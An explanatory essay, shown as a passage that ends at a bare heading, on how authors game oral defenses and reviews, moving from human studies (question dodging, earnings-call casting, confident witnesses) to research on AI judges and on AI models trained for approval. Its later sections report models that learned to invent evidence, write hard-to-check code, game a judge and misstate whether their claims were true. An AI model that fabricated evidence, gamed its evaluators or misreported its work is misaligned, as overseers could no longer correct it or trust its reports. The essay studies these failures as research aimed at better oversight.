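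Many people who forgot the question misremembered it as one that fitted the answer. In the fourth experiment, 44 percent of those who heard the dodge without on-screen text believed that the question had been about health care. The answer itself was clear, since 94 percent of 48 other people who read it on paper correctly matched it to a question about health care.

Rogers and Norton argue that listeners have limited attention and by default use it to decide whether they like and trust the speaker, while assuming that the answer will be relevant. In the first experiment, they told a third group to think about how they felt about the speakers. Only 25 percent of that group remembered the question about drugs, which is no better than guessing. Listeners stop assuming that an answer is relevant when it is far enough from the question. When the question was about the War on Terror, 70 percent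 remembered it, and they liked the speaker less.

The third experiment compared a fluent dodge with a halting answer to the question asked. For the halting answer, an actor used the same words as the original health care answer but added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Participants rated how trustworthy, likable, honest and capable the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 6. The halting answer to the right question averaged 2.78. The fluent answer to the wrong question averaged 3.24, almost the same as the 3.31 for a fluent answer to the right one. Listeners easily notice hesitation, but they have to remember the question to notice that an answer is irrelevant. An author who cannot answer a question well may therefore do better to answer a similar one fluently.

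The evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. With no special instructions, between 39 and 67 percent of participants remembered the question about drugs, and in two of the four experiments most did. In the second experiment, participants who could recall the question after a similar-question dodge rated the speaker about the same as those who couldn't, so some listeners apparently knew what the question had been and didn't mind.

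Keeping the question visible on screen raised correct recall from 39 to 88 percent, but Rogers and Norton did not report whether it also lowered the dodger's ratings. In a defense, an examiner would therefore need both to keep the question in view and to score the answer against it. Rogers and Norton also warn that a vague summary such as "the economy" could help the dodger. Suppose the board reviewing the footbridge puts the word "loads" on a screen. The engineer can talk about safety margins and appear to be on topic. If the screen instead shows the question "Which site plan does the load figure come from?", she has to name the plan, or the board will see that she hasn't.

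These participants were spectators. An examiner who has read the work and asked the question should remember the question better, and can ask it again. The other panel members are more like the spectators, especially late in a long session. Rogers and Norton leave open whether face-to-face questioning makes dodges easier to notice, since conversation also takes up attention. Dishonest debaters use similar evasions even against an opponent whose job is to expose them.

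### Choosing who asks

Managers can also steer an earnings call because they often decide which analysts get to speak. Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2013), in *Playing Favorites*, call this "casting" the call. They identified firms that disproportionately took questions from analysts who recommended the firm's shares, and tracked what happened to those firms.

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes one of their examples. Eleven analysts covered the April 2007 call of Sealed Air, a packaging company, but the company took questions only from those who rated it highly. These analysts complimented the firm and joked with its chief executive, but did not press him about the coming quarter. Three months later, Sealed Air missed expectations and reported its first quarter of negative cash flow.

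More generally, firms that cast their calls went on to have more negative earnings surprises (profits below what analysts expected) and more often had to correct their published accounts. Cohen and colleagues calculated that an investor who bet against these firms and in favor of those that did not cast their calls could have earned as much as 1.49 percent a month, or almost 18 percent a year, beyond what ordinary risk would explain. They found similar results in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

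This correlation does not prove that managers chose the analysts to hide bad news, since they might call on people they know well who also happen to be supporters. But two further findings point toward concealment. The published version, *Casting conference calls*, reports that casting was linked to narrowly meeting earnings expectations and to heavier use of accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment, so these firms had more to hide, or at least more to explain. Their shares also did relatively well around the call but badly later, especially around the next call on which the firm stopped casting and critics could ask questions.

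Investors in Lee's study marked down scripted answers within two days, whereas casting seems to have fooled them for months. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods. A plausible explanation for the difference is that anyone on the call can hear that an answer sounds rehearsed, but only someone who knows who was waiting to ask a question would notice that a skeptical analyst never got to.

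Authors in other kinds of defense sometimes have a say in who questions them. Finn tells doctoral candidates to find out whether they may suggest an examiner or object to a likely one. This is reasonable because a thesis on a narrow subject needs an examiner who understands it and has no grudge against the author. In JPL's design reviews, a manager above the project appoints the board, which gives the project less influence. The footbridge engineer would have less to fear from experts on girders than from someone in the stadium's planning office.

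### When preparation does harm

Competent authors also prepare for questioning. An engineer who looks up a figure the night before will answer more accurately than one who relies on memory, and a nervous candidate may need to rehearse to explain a sound thesis. Lee accepts that scripting can be the lesser evil for managers who might otherwise reveal something damaging. Examiners who treated every polished answer as a warning sign would penalize careful authors along with evasive ones.

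A better test of preparation is whether it makes a flaw in the work easier or harder to find. If an engineer prepares to defend the 3-kilonewton figure by noting the date of the site brief and bringing a copy, the board can see that the brief is out of date, whether or not she suspects a problem. If she instead prepares a fluent paragraph about safety margins, she draws the board's attention away from the brief.

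By this standard, a mock viva before submission helps even if the candidate only wants to pass. After submission, preparing to admit a weakness helps the examiner, but preparing a sentence to move the conversation along does not. The candidate who turned a question about himself into a speech about his drug trial did little harm, since the examiners had read the thesis and could ask anything next. Choosing only friendly analysts does more harm, because it removes the people most likely to ask about a problem.

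Madoff's advice to know little fails the test most clearly. Even a truthful witness who has avoided learning about the trades deprives the examiner of evidence. The advice was also secret, which made it worse, whereas Trafford and Leshem published their 12 questions, so examiners can see what candidates rehearse and ask about something else. Psychologists have tested how well such unexpected questions expose prepared liars.

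Examiners rarely see an author prepare, so they often cannot apply the test directly. They can still ask for evidence unaffected by preparation. Kotz told the Senate that his office was considering several reforms, including a rule requiring examiners to check a sample of trades or balances with an outside body such as DTC when there were specific allegations of fraud. The result would not depend on how well a witness had rehearsed. The check would be little burden to an honest firm, since the outside records would match its own.

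## Do fluency and confidence win reviews on their own?

An author can also gain from how an answer sounds. Researchers measure this by varying the delivery while keeping the content fixed, or by scoring the two separately. People tend to favor expressive and confident speakers, though speakers can lose this advantage when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. In a 2026 experiment with AI judges, extra rhetoric made little difference, but an ordinary plausible explanation made most judges more likely to accept a wrong answer.

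### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published a study of an actor who lectured on a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, gave him an impressive invented biography, and had him speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) describes the lecture as double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The three audiences, 55 people in all, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

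The hour-long talk resembles a defense because it came with 30 minutes of discussion. According to Significance, a statistics magazine, listeners asked many questions and were satisfied with the replies.

The Doctor Fox study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Every audience got the same lecture in the same lively style, so the study cannot show whether a dull version would have scored lower. The listeners were not mathematicians, and none of them had to judge whether the lecture was sound. Walker points out in a comment on the study that the questionnaire asked whether the talk had stimulated their thinking, but not whether they had understood it. Over 90 percent said it had stimulated their thinking. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and rejected the idea that the actor had "seduced" his listeners into believing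 they had learned something.

A better-controlled experiment varied both the content of a lecture and how expressive the lecturer was. The summary in Discover reports that 207 students rated the lectures and then took a 26-item test. Students who saw an expressive lecturer scored higher, so the delivery helped them learn. But their ratings did not depend on how much the lecture covered, while ratings of lectures with flat delivery did. An examiner who knows the subject should notice gaps that a student would not, but the experiment did not test that.

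### Job interviews and medical examinations

Unlike Dr. Fox's audiences, job interviewers have to reach a verdict, which employers can later compare with the person's work. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) combined the results of many interview studies and found that candidates' appearance, verbal and nonverbal behavior, and impression management (tactics such as self-promotion and flattery) were more closely related to interviewers' ratings than to later job performance. Impression management had a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings and 0.15 with performance ratings.

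Range restriction may explain part of that gap. Employers can rate job performance only for people they hired, and if interviewers favor skilled self-presenters, those hires will differ less in that skill than the applicants did. Still, interviewers seem to give self-presentation more weight than its link with job performance justifies.

The effect was particularly strong in unstructured interviews, where interviewers choose questions as they go. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers usually score the answers on a common scale, so general impressions have less influence. A viva is closer to an unstructured interview, because the examiners write most of their questions for one thesis.

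Medical examiners often rate communication as well as clinical knowledge, and the two ratings tend to go together. Houston and Myford's *Judges' perception of candidates' organization and communication* analyzed a medical specialty board's 2002 oral exam, in which 99 senior doctors examined 684 physicians. Candidates' ratings for clinical competence correctly predicted 80 percent of the time whether an examiner would call their organization and communication acceptable. But always guessing "unacceptable" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, because the detailed figures imply that roughly that share of the communication ratings were "unacceptable".

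*Clinical communication skills compared with written and oral examination performance* reports a similar pattern among 403 pharmacy students over three years. Their oral exam scores correlated more strongly with teachers' ratings of their communication (0.49) than with their written exam scores (0.19), so the oral exam evidently measured something the written one did not.

Neither study shows that good communication won candidates marks they did not deserve. Knowledge may make people speak more clearly, or clear speakers may be better at showing what they know. The same examiners also gave both the communication and clinical scores. Houston and Myford suggest a halo effect, in which an examiner's overall impression influences each rating. This can work in either direction, so an examiner impressed by a correct diagnosis may decide that the candidate also spoke well. To separate these explanations,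 a study would need raters who judge only communication.

### The confidence heuristic

Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the confidence heuristic, argued that people usually express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners therefore find confident speakers more persuasive. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who know more express more confidence, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive.

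In the first experiment, pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one. They could talk but not see each other's picture. In a pilot study, people working alone with a good likeness chose the right face 73 percent of the time, and their average confidence in those choices was 71 out of 100. With a poor likeness, people were wrong 93 percent of the time, and their confidence in the wrong choices averaged 38. A partner who listened for confidence would therefore learn something about who had the better evidence.

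Pulford and colleagues confirmed that better evidence made students more confident and more persuasive. The effect was much larger when the task used geometric shapes instead of faces. It was about as strong when partners typed messages as when they talked face to face, so confidence can persuade without voice or posture. Students with strong evidence typically suggested an answer first, which may have helped persuade their partners.

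These students both wanted to find the right face, because each one's pay depended on both partners' choices. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to cases like this, where people have shared interests. A used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years is unlikely to persuade a customer, because the dealer wants the sale whether or not the car will last.

Authors in a defense can be in either position. Like the board, the footbridge engineer with the outdated site brief wants the bridge to be safe, and her confidence reflects what she believes. The engineer who is hiding the stadium has the dealer's motive. A board that cannot tell the two apart has no good way to decide how much to trust their confidence.

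### When a confident speaker is wrong

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted to being uncertain, except in the two versions where the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. In those versions, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

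In a second experiment, 103 people compared a confident and an uncertain witness who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness more. Then they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, about what they were doing earlier that day, and they found the uncertain witness more credible.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) explains the reversal through calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A witness who was unsure and turned out to be wrong had good reason to be unsure. From two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration.

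The correction works only if the listener learns of the error. Tenney's participants learned of it because the researchers gave them the facts. In a defense, the engineer who assures the board that 3 kilonewtons is right loses credibility only if someone produces the plans for the stadium. The board may have disbanded by the time the error is discovered. The author can also explain the error away, as Madoff did with the SEC's examiners.

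People do not always penalize a confident speaker, even for a proven error. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose between a confident partner and a cautious one for a task of recognizing emotions in photographs of faces. The pair's average score would affect the participant's chance of winning $50.

Half of the participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. In the videos, the confident candidate spread his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke in an assured voice, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average in practice.

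| How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing scores | Chose the confident candidate after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| Through voice and posture | 69% | 67% |

Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with 201 people and a different task, and got similar results. They attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A score can refute a candidate's claim that he did better than most people, but sitting back and speaking firmly makes no specific claim to refute. In a later experiment, the candidate's manner also counted against him when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

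An examiner can use this by asking authors to state how confident they are. The board cannot later hold it against the engineer that she seemed relaxed about crowd loading. But if it asks how sure she is that the bridge will never need to carry more than 3 kilonewtons, it can record her answer and check it against the stadium plans.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

The text of a typed answer can influence a judge model even though the model cannot see the author's posture. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 multimodal models, which process both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things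 that are not there.

The main test used 180 proposed answers, of which 96 were incorrect and 84 correct. An AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, produced the answers and the explanations. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the accompanying text:

- **Plain:** an ordinary justification of the answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote while producing the answer.
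- **Persuasive:** an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.
- **Vacuous:** generic text that looked like an explanation but had no content specific to the question.
- **Mismatched:** a reasoning trace for a different question in the same subject area.

Any explanation that supported an answer made the judges less likely to reject it, whether or not it was right. The table gives averages across the 14 judges.

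| Text shown with the answer | Incorrect answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The other two conditions show that fluent text was not enough. Vacuous explanations made the judges slightly stricter. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges stricter and raised their rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 percentage points. An explanation had to support the particular answer to win acceptance, but its claims about the image could be false.

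On average, persuasion techniques added nothing to a plain justification. The techniques that other models rated as most rhetorical were no more effective than the rest, and threats worked about as well as dense information. However, the techniques' average ratings for rhetoric ranged only from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the plain justifications, so rhetoric that is much heavier might still have an effect.

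Pointing at the picture helped incorrect answers get accepted. In a separate test with 12 judges, a plain explanation cut the share of incorrect answers that judges rejected from 73.0 to 57.5 percent. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50.3 percent, although the box proved only that the object was in the picture.

### More lenient or less able to tell right from wrong?

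A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it has become more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let W be the share of incorrect answers that a judge rejects and C the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

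discriminability = z(W) − z(C)

criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)].

Discriminability rises when a judge rejects more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. The criterion falls when the judge rejects fewer of both. Based on the averages in the table, discriminability rises from about 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with a plain one, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84.

Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, with confidence intervals that excluded zero, so the judges became more lenient on average. Discriminability, their ability to tell correct from incorrect, rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change.

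This shift barely changed overall accuracy. Without explanations, the average judge rejected about 41 of the 96 incorrect answers and 20 of the 84 correct ones. With plain explanations, it rejected about 29 incorrect answers and 11 correct ones. It accepted 12 more wrong answers but also 9 more right ones, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

In a review where most work is sound, the same shift would look like an improvement. Suppose a judge with these average rates assesses 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Plain explanations would raise the judge's accuracy from about 73 to 82 percent but reduce the number of wrong answers it caught from 42 to 30. A developer who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped. But they might have made the review worse for a bridge or a drug, where one bad approval can matter more than many unnecessary delays.

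The effect also varied widely between judges. The eight open models (2 to 32 billion parameters) rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer, but the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Plain explanations made Luna a better judge, because it also rejected fewer correct answers. On a separate set of images, though, explanations made even Luna more lenient.

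When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time if a plausible explanation was added. It accepted the answer only 10 percent of the time when the added text was vacuous, so random variation doesn't explain most of these reversals.

Cai and colleagues cite two related findings from 2026. Tu, Ni and Bi found that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judge models, and Zou and colleagues found that judges prefer more informative answers even when these conflict with the image.

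### What transcripts and fixed rubrics change

Grading from a transcript removes voice, posture and appearance. If the transcript left out the "um"s, the halting speaker in Rogers and Norton's experiment would have had no disadvantage against the fluent one. A transcript also removes the confident manner for which Tenney's candidates were not penalized when they turned out to have done badly. Confident wording remains and can still persuade, as it did among students who exchanged typed messages, but a written claim is easier to check later than a tone of voice.

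A fixed rubric specifies what examiners should score. Measurement Research Associates, which writes about the scoring of certification exams, recommends rating each task separately instead of giving a single overall rating, because an examiner who gives one overall rating combines everything mentally and leaves little record of how. Separate ratings do not guarantee independent judgments, since the medical examiners who may have shown a halo effect also gave separate ratings. Examiners using a rubric can also consistently reward the wrong thing. Longer answers scored higher in the Bar-Ilan exam, which used transcripts and a fixed scale.

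Plausible explanations can raise the ratings of incorrect answers even when judges work from written text and choose from a fixed set of verdicts, as Cai's judges did. The effect persisted when the researchers switched to numerical scales or told the judges to reason before deciding. It grew when the answer and explanation came as a single response, as they usually do in a defense. In that format, explanations raised the ratings by 20 to 23 percent of the scale, compared with about 14 percent in the main test.

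Cai and colleagues also tried changing the judges' instructions. Telling ten of the judges to decide conservatively increased the number of wrong answers they rejected by 25 percent, and telling them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13 percent. The results varied by model. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1 point.

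Judges were harder to mislead when they could answer the question themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 percent of the time on their own, they rejected 84 percent of deliberately wrong answers, and 77 percent when the answers came with a persuasive argument. If the footbridge board's rubric gave marks for explaining the load figure, the engineer could earn them with a clear paragraph about why 3 kilonewtons suits a quiet footpath. An examiner who had already worked out the load from the current site plans would be much less likely to accept that explanation.

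## Would AI authors selected or trained to pass questioning learn to game it?

AI authors would probably learn to game questioning if the examiner could not check the work and convincing answers were easier to produce than sound work. AI models that researchers trained to win a judge's approval have fabricated evidence, written faulty programs that were hard to inspect, and impersonated the judge. Some of these models also got better at the task, at least for a while. Selection alone doesn't teach authors to game questioning, but it can still fill the approved group with authors that are good at defending unsound work.

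### Selecting the authors that pass

Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI authors. Five percent do sound work and pass a defense 95% of the time. Another 5% are skilled performers who do unsound work but pass 90% of the time. The other 90% do unsound work, defend it badly and pass 10% of the time. The developer discards every author that fails and questions the rest again.

| Rounds | Sound authors left | Skilled performers left | Plain failures left | Sound share |
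|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 9,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 475 | 450 | 900 | 26% |
| 2 | 451 | 405 | 90 | 48% |
| 3 | 429 | 365 | 9 | 53% |
| 10 | 299 | 174 | 0 | 63% |

Two rounds raise the share of sound authors from 5% to 48%, but they also raise the share of performers from 5% to 43%. Almost all of the improvement comes from removing plain failures, so further rounds achieve little once those are gone.

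The ratio of the pass rates explains why. Each round multiplies the number of sound authors per plain failure by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. It multiplies the number of sound authors per performer by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Because the pool starts with equal numbers of sound authors and performers, after n rounds

sound authors / performers = (0.95 / 0.90)ⁿ.

Reaching nine sound authors for every performer would take 41 rounds. By then, bad luck would have eliminated 88% of the sound authors too.

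The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, which probably overstates how much a second round helps. A judge model that accepts a stock answer once will probably accept it again, so a performer that has passed one round is more likely than average to pass the next. A different kind of test would help more than repeated questioning. If the second round were a direct check of the work that only 10% of unsound authors passed, regardless of how well they answered questions, 77% of the authors who passed both rounds would be sound, instead of 48%.

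These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the performers pass. If they passed only half the time, two rounds of questioning would leave a group that was 68% sound.

### Selecting the most persuasive answers

A developer can also select among one author's answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and another model picks the one it scores highest. If one answer in 20 is a convincing defense of something false, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. Selection can therefore make an author that rarely misleads anyone do so often, without changing the author.

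*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method on consultants and debaters. These AI experts could read a short science-fiction story, while the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it without seeing the text. A tool marked which of the experts' quotes appeared in the story. The judge could question each consultant, which argued for the correct answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half.

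| Help the judge received | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges became less accurate as selection made consultants more persuasive, but more accurate as it made debaters more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, a model arguing for a wrong answer has to overcome an opponent with access to the same story.

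In debate, human judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. In consultancy, human judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human consultants in which many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

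Part of the damage came from a gullible judge. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a consultant and b the share of wrong ones. If the consultant is right half the time, then

judge accuracy = ½ × (a + 1 − b).

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If half the answers are wrong, a judge that accepts 90% of all answers accepts at least 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A judge less inclined to agree might have been more accurate with the same consultants.

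*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat, because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes similar criticism from other researchers.

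A more realistic version, open consultancy, lets the consultant choose which answer to defend. An AI author is usually in this position because it defends work it produced itself. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so a and b in the formula were equal. A developer who used such a judge's approval as a reward would reinforce the consultant's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

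### What training adds

Training can create authors that pass questioning without sound work, while selection can only find those already in the pool. With enough training, an author that used to fail questioning may learn either to do sound work or to pass without it. If the judge gives both outcomes the same score, the reward does not favor sound work.

The outcome then depends on whether sound work or performance is easier to learn. Suppose a model designs footbridges and fails most of its defenses. Sound work would require it to find the current site plans, notice the stadium, work out the crowd load and redesign the girders, and it might get no extra reward until it could do all of this. Performance might only require it to mention a generous safety margin whenever someone asked about loads. The reward rises at once if the judge accepts that answer, but if the judge checks the load figure,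 the shortcut earns nothing and sound work becomes the easier way for the model to raise its reward.

Training can only reinforce behavior that the model tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) tested this in mathematics, with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. The researchers rigged one judge to accept any answer that lacked the usual box. In one experiment, the model exploited this loophole from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. But a model that the researchers had not seeded with unboxed answers produced only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge.

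An obscure loophole may therefore go unused for a long time. But language models constantly produce fluent justifications, so if a judge rewards plausible explanations of wrong answers, as most of the judges that Cai and colleagues tested did, training can reinforce such explanations from the start.

### Training for human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can teach models to fool people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high ratings from people. Having people rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually use an automatic reward that imitates human raters.

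Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried one reward that imitated people's judgments of arguments on this type of question and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they first observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

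They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model, before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten programming students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
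|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, although the models became barely more likely to be correct. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

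In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the full dataset. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear layout made the error easy to find. The evaluators' tests worked much like an examiner's questions, and training had improved performance on the expected kind of question. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the result was not due to laziness.

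Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, given only for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than with the imitation reward. Most of the damage therefore appears to have come from the weakness of the imitation reward rather than from training itself.

### The criticism of Wen's experiment

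In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic. In the reading experiments, the model that gave the reward saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could judge whether an argument sounded good but couldn't check it against the story.

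The model in training was not given much of the story either. The critics estimate that the code cut each passage so short that 86 to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. Even a model trained to answer correctly would usually have had to guess. The critics also found that the code cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

They reran one of the three settings, reading with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, used a newer base model, and told the author to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again, the author learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. So the missing text mattered, but the model or the instructions must have mattered too.

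Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators often lack time to check a long source, and that many companies shorten texts because they cannot afford to train on long ones. They also stood by calling the behavior unintended, because they had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. The critics objected that the paper had not disclosed these limits, and that a competent developer would normally fix them.

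The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the other reading experiment. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming effect. The finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular trained models therefore stands. But at least for reading tasks, the experiment cannot establish that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size.

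The experiment is useful for thinking about defenses even if its critics are right. On their account, the author could not find the right answer and the judge could not check it, so the author could only learn to persuade. An examiner would create similar conditions by questioning an AI author about work the examiner has not read, on a problem the author cannot solve. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

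### Training consultants and debaters

Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of reading task, but trained models to produce persuasive answers instead of selecting them as Khan and colleagues had. The judge in the earlier work had been gullible, so they first trained their own judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts to make its confidence better match its accuracy. They then trained small Llama models as consultants and debaters, rewarding them for the judge's confidence in their side.

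Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training left accuracy about the same, although the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant rose from 36% to 50%. In the formula from Khan's experiment, accuracy depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. If accuracy stayed constant while agreement rose by 14 points, both acceptance rates must have risen by about 14 points. Arnesen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68% for consultancy, which would mean that acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 18% to 32%. The judge had become more lenient without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much as Cai's judges did when they saw plausible explanations.

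Training also changed the speeches. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after training. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though their results varied so much that this trend was barely significant. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first.

The consultants' persuasiveness also depended more on the particular judge than the debaters' did. Win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that worked mainly on the judge used in their training. A developer could check for this kind of gaming by using an examiner that took no part in training.

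The debaters' rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading both sides. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might still come up with arguments too confusing for a judge to follow.

### Rewarding persuasion over several turns

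Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, to convict. After each turn, the juror replied and gave its probability of convicting. Training rewarded increases in that probability and, to a small extent, correct formatting.

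The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence supplied for the case, but as training made them much more persuasive, they also invented more. With a juror that started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

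The smaller model used invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against a skeptical one. An examiner who demands more convincing answers but cannot check them may reward authors for inventing better ones.

Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true according to the case record. In one version, the question stood alone. In another, the court interrupted the prosecutor mid-argument and demanded a truthful answer. As training went on, the models became more likely to say that the invented claims were true. They were also wrong more often when the question interrupted an argument than when it stood alone.

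Simply asking these authors about their claims would therefore have become less useful during training. Wei and colleagues conclude that some inventions were mistakes the model did not recognize, rather than deliberate deception. Their test separates the two only roughly, since a model acting as prosecutor might also answer falsely to protect its case. But errors rose even when the question was asked on its own, which suggests that the models were losing some ability to recognize unsupported claims.

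Extra training restored that ability, making the models almost perfect at identifying invented evidence when asked, but they still used about as many improper tactics as before. Telling them which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Their private reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was forbidden before they used it.

Penalizing improper tactics worked better. When another AI model looked for them and training subtracted points for each one, the average number per trial fell by 55 to 57%. The models were less persuasive than they would have been without the penalties, and distortion of the evidence was harder to reduce than coercive language. The penalties also depended on a full list of the evidence, which an examiner may not have.

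### Training against a critic

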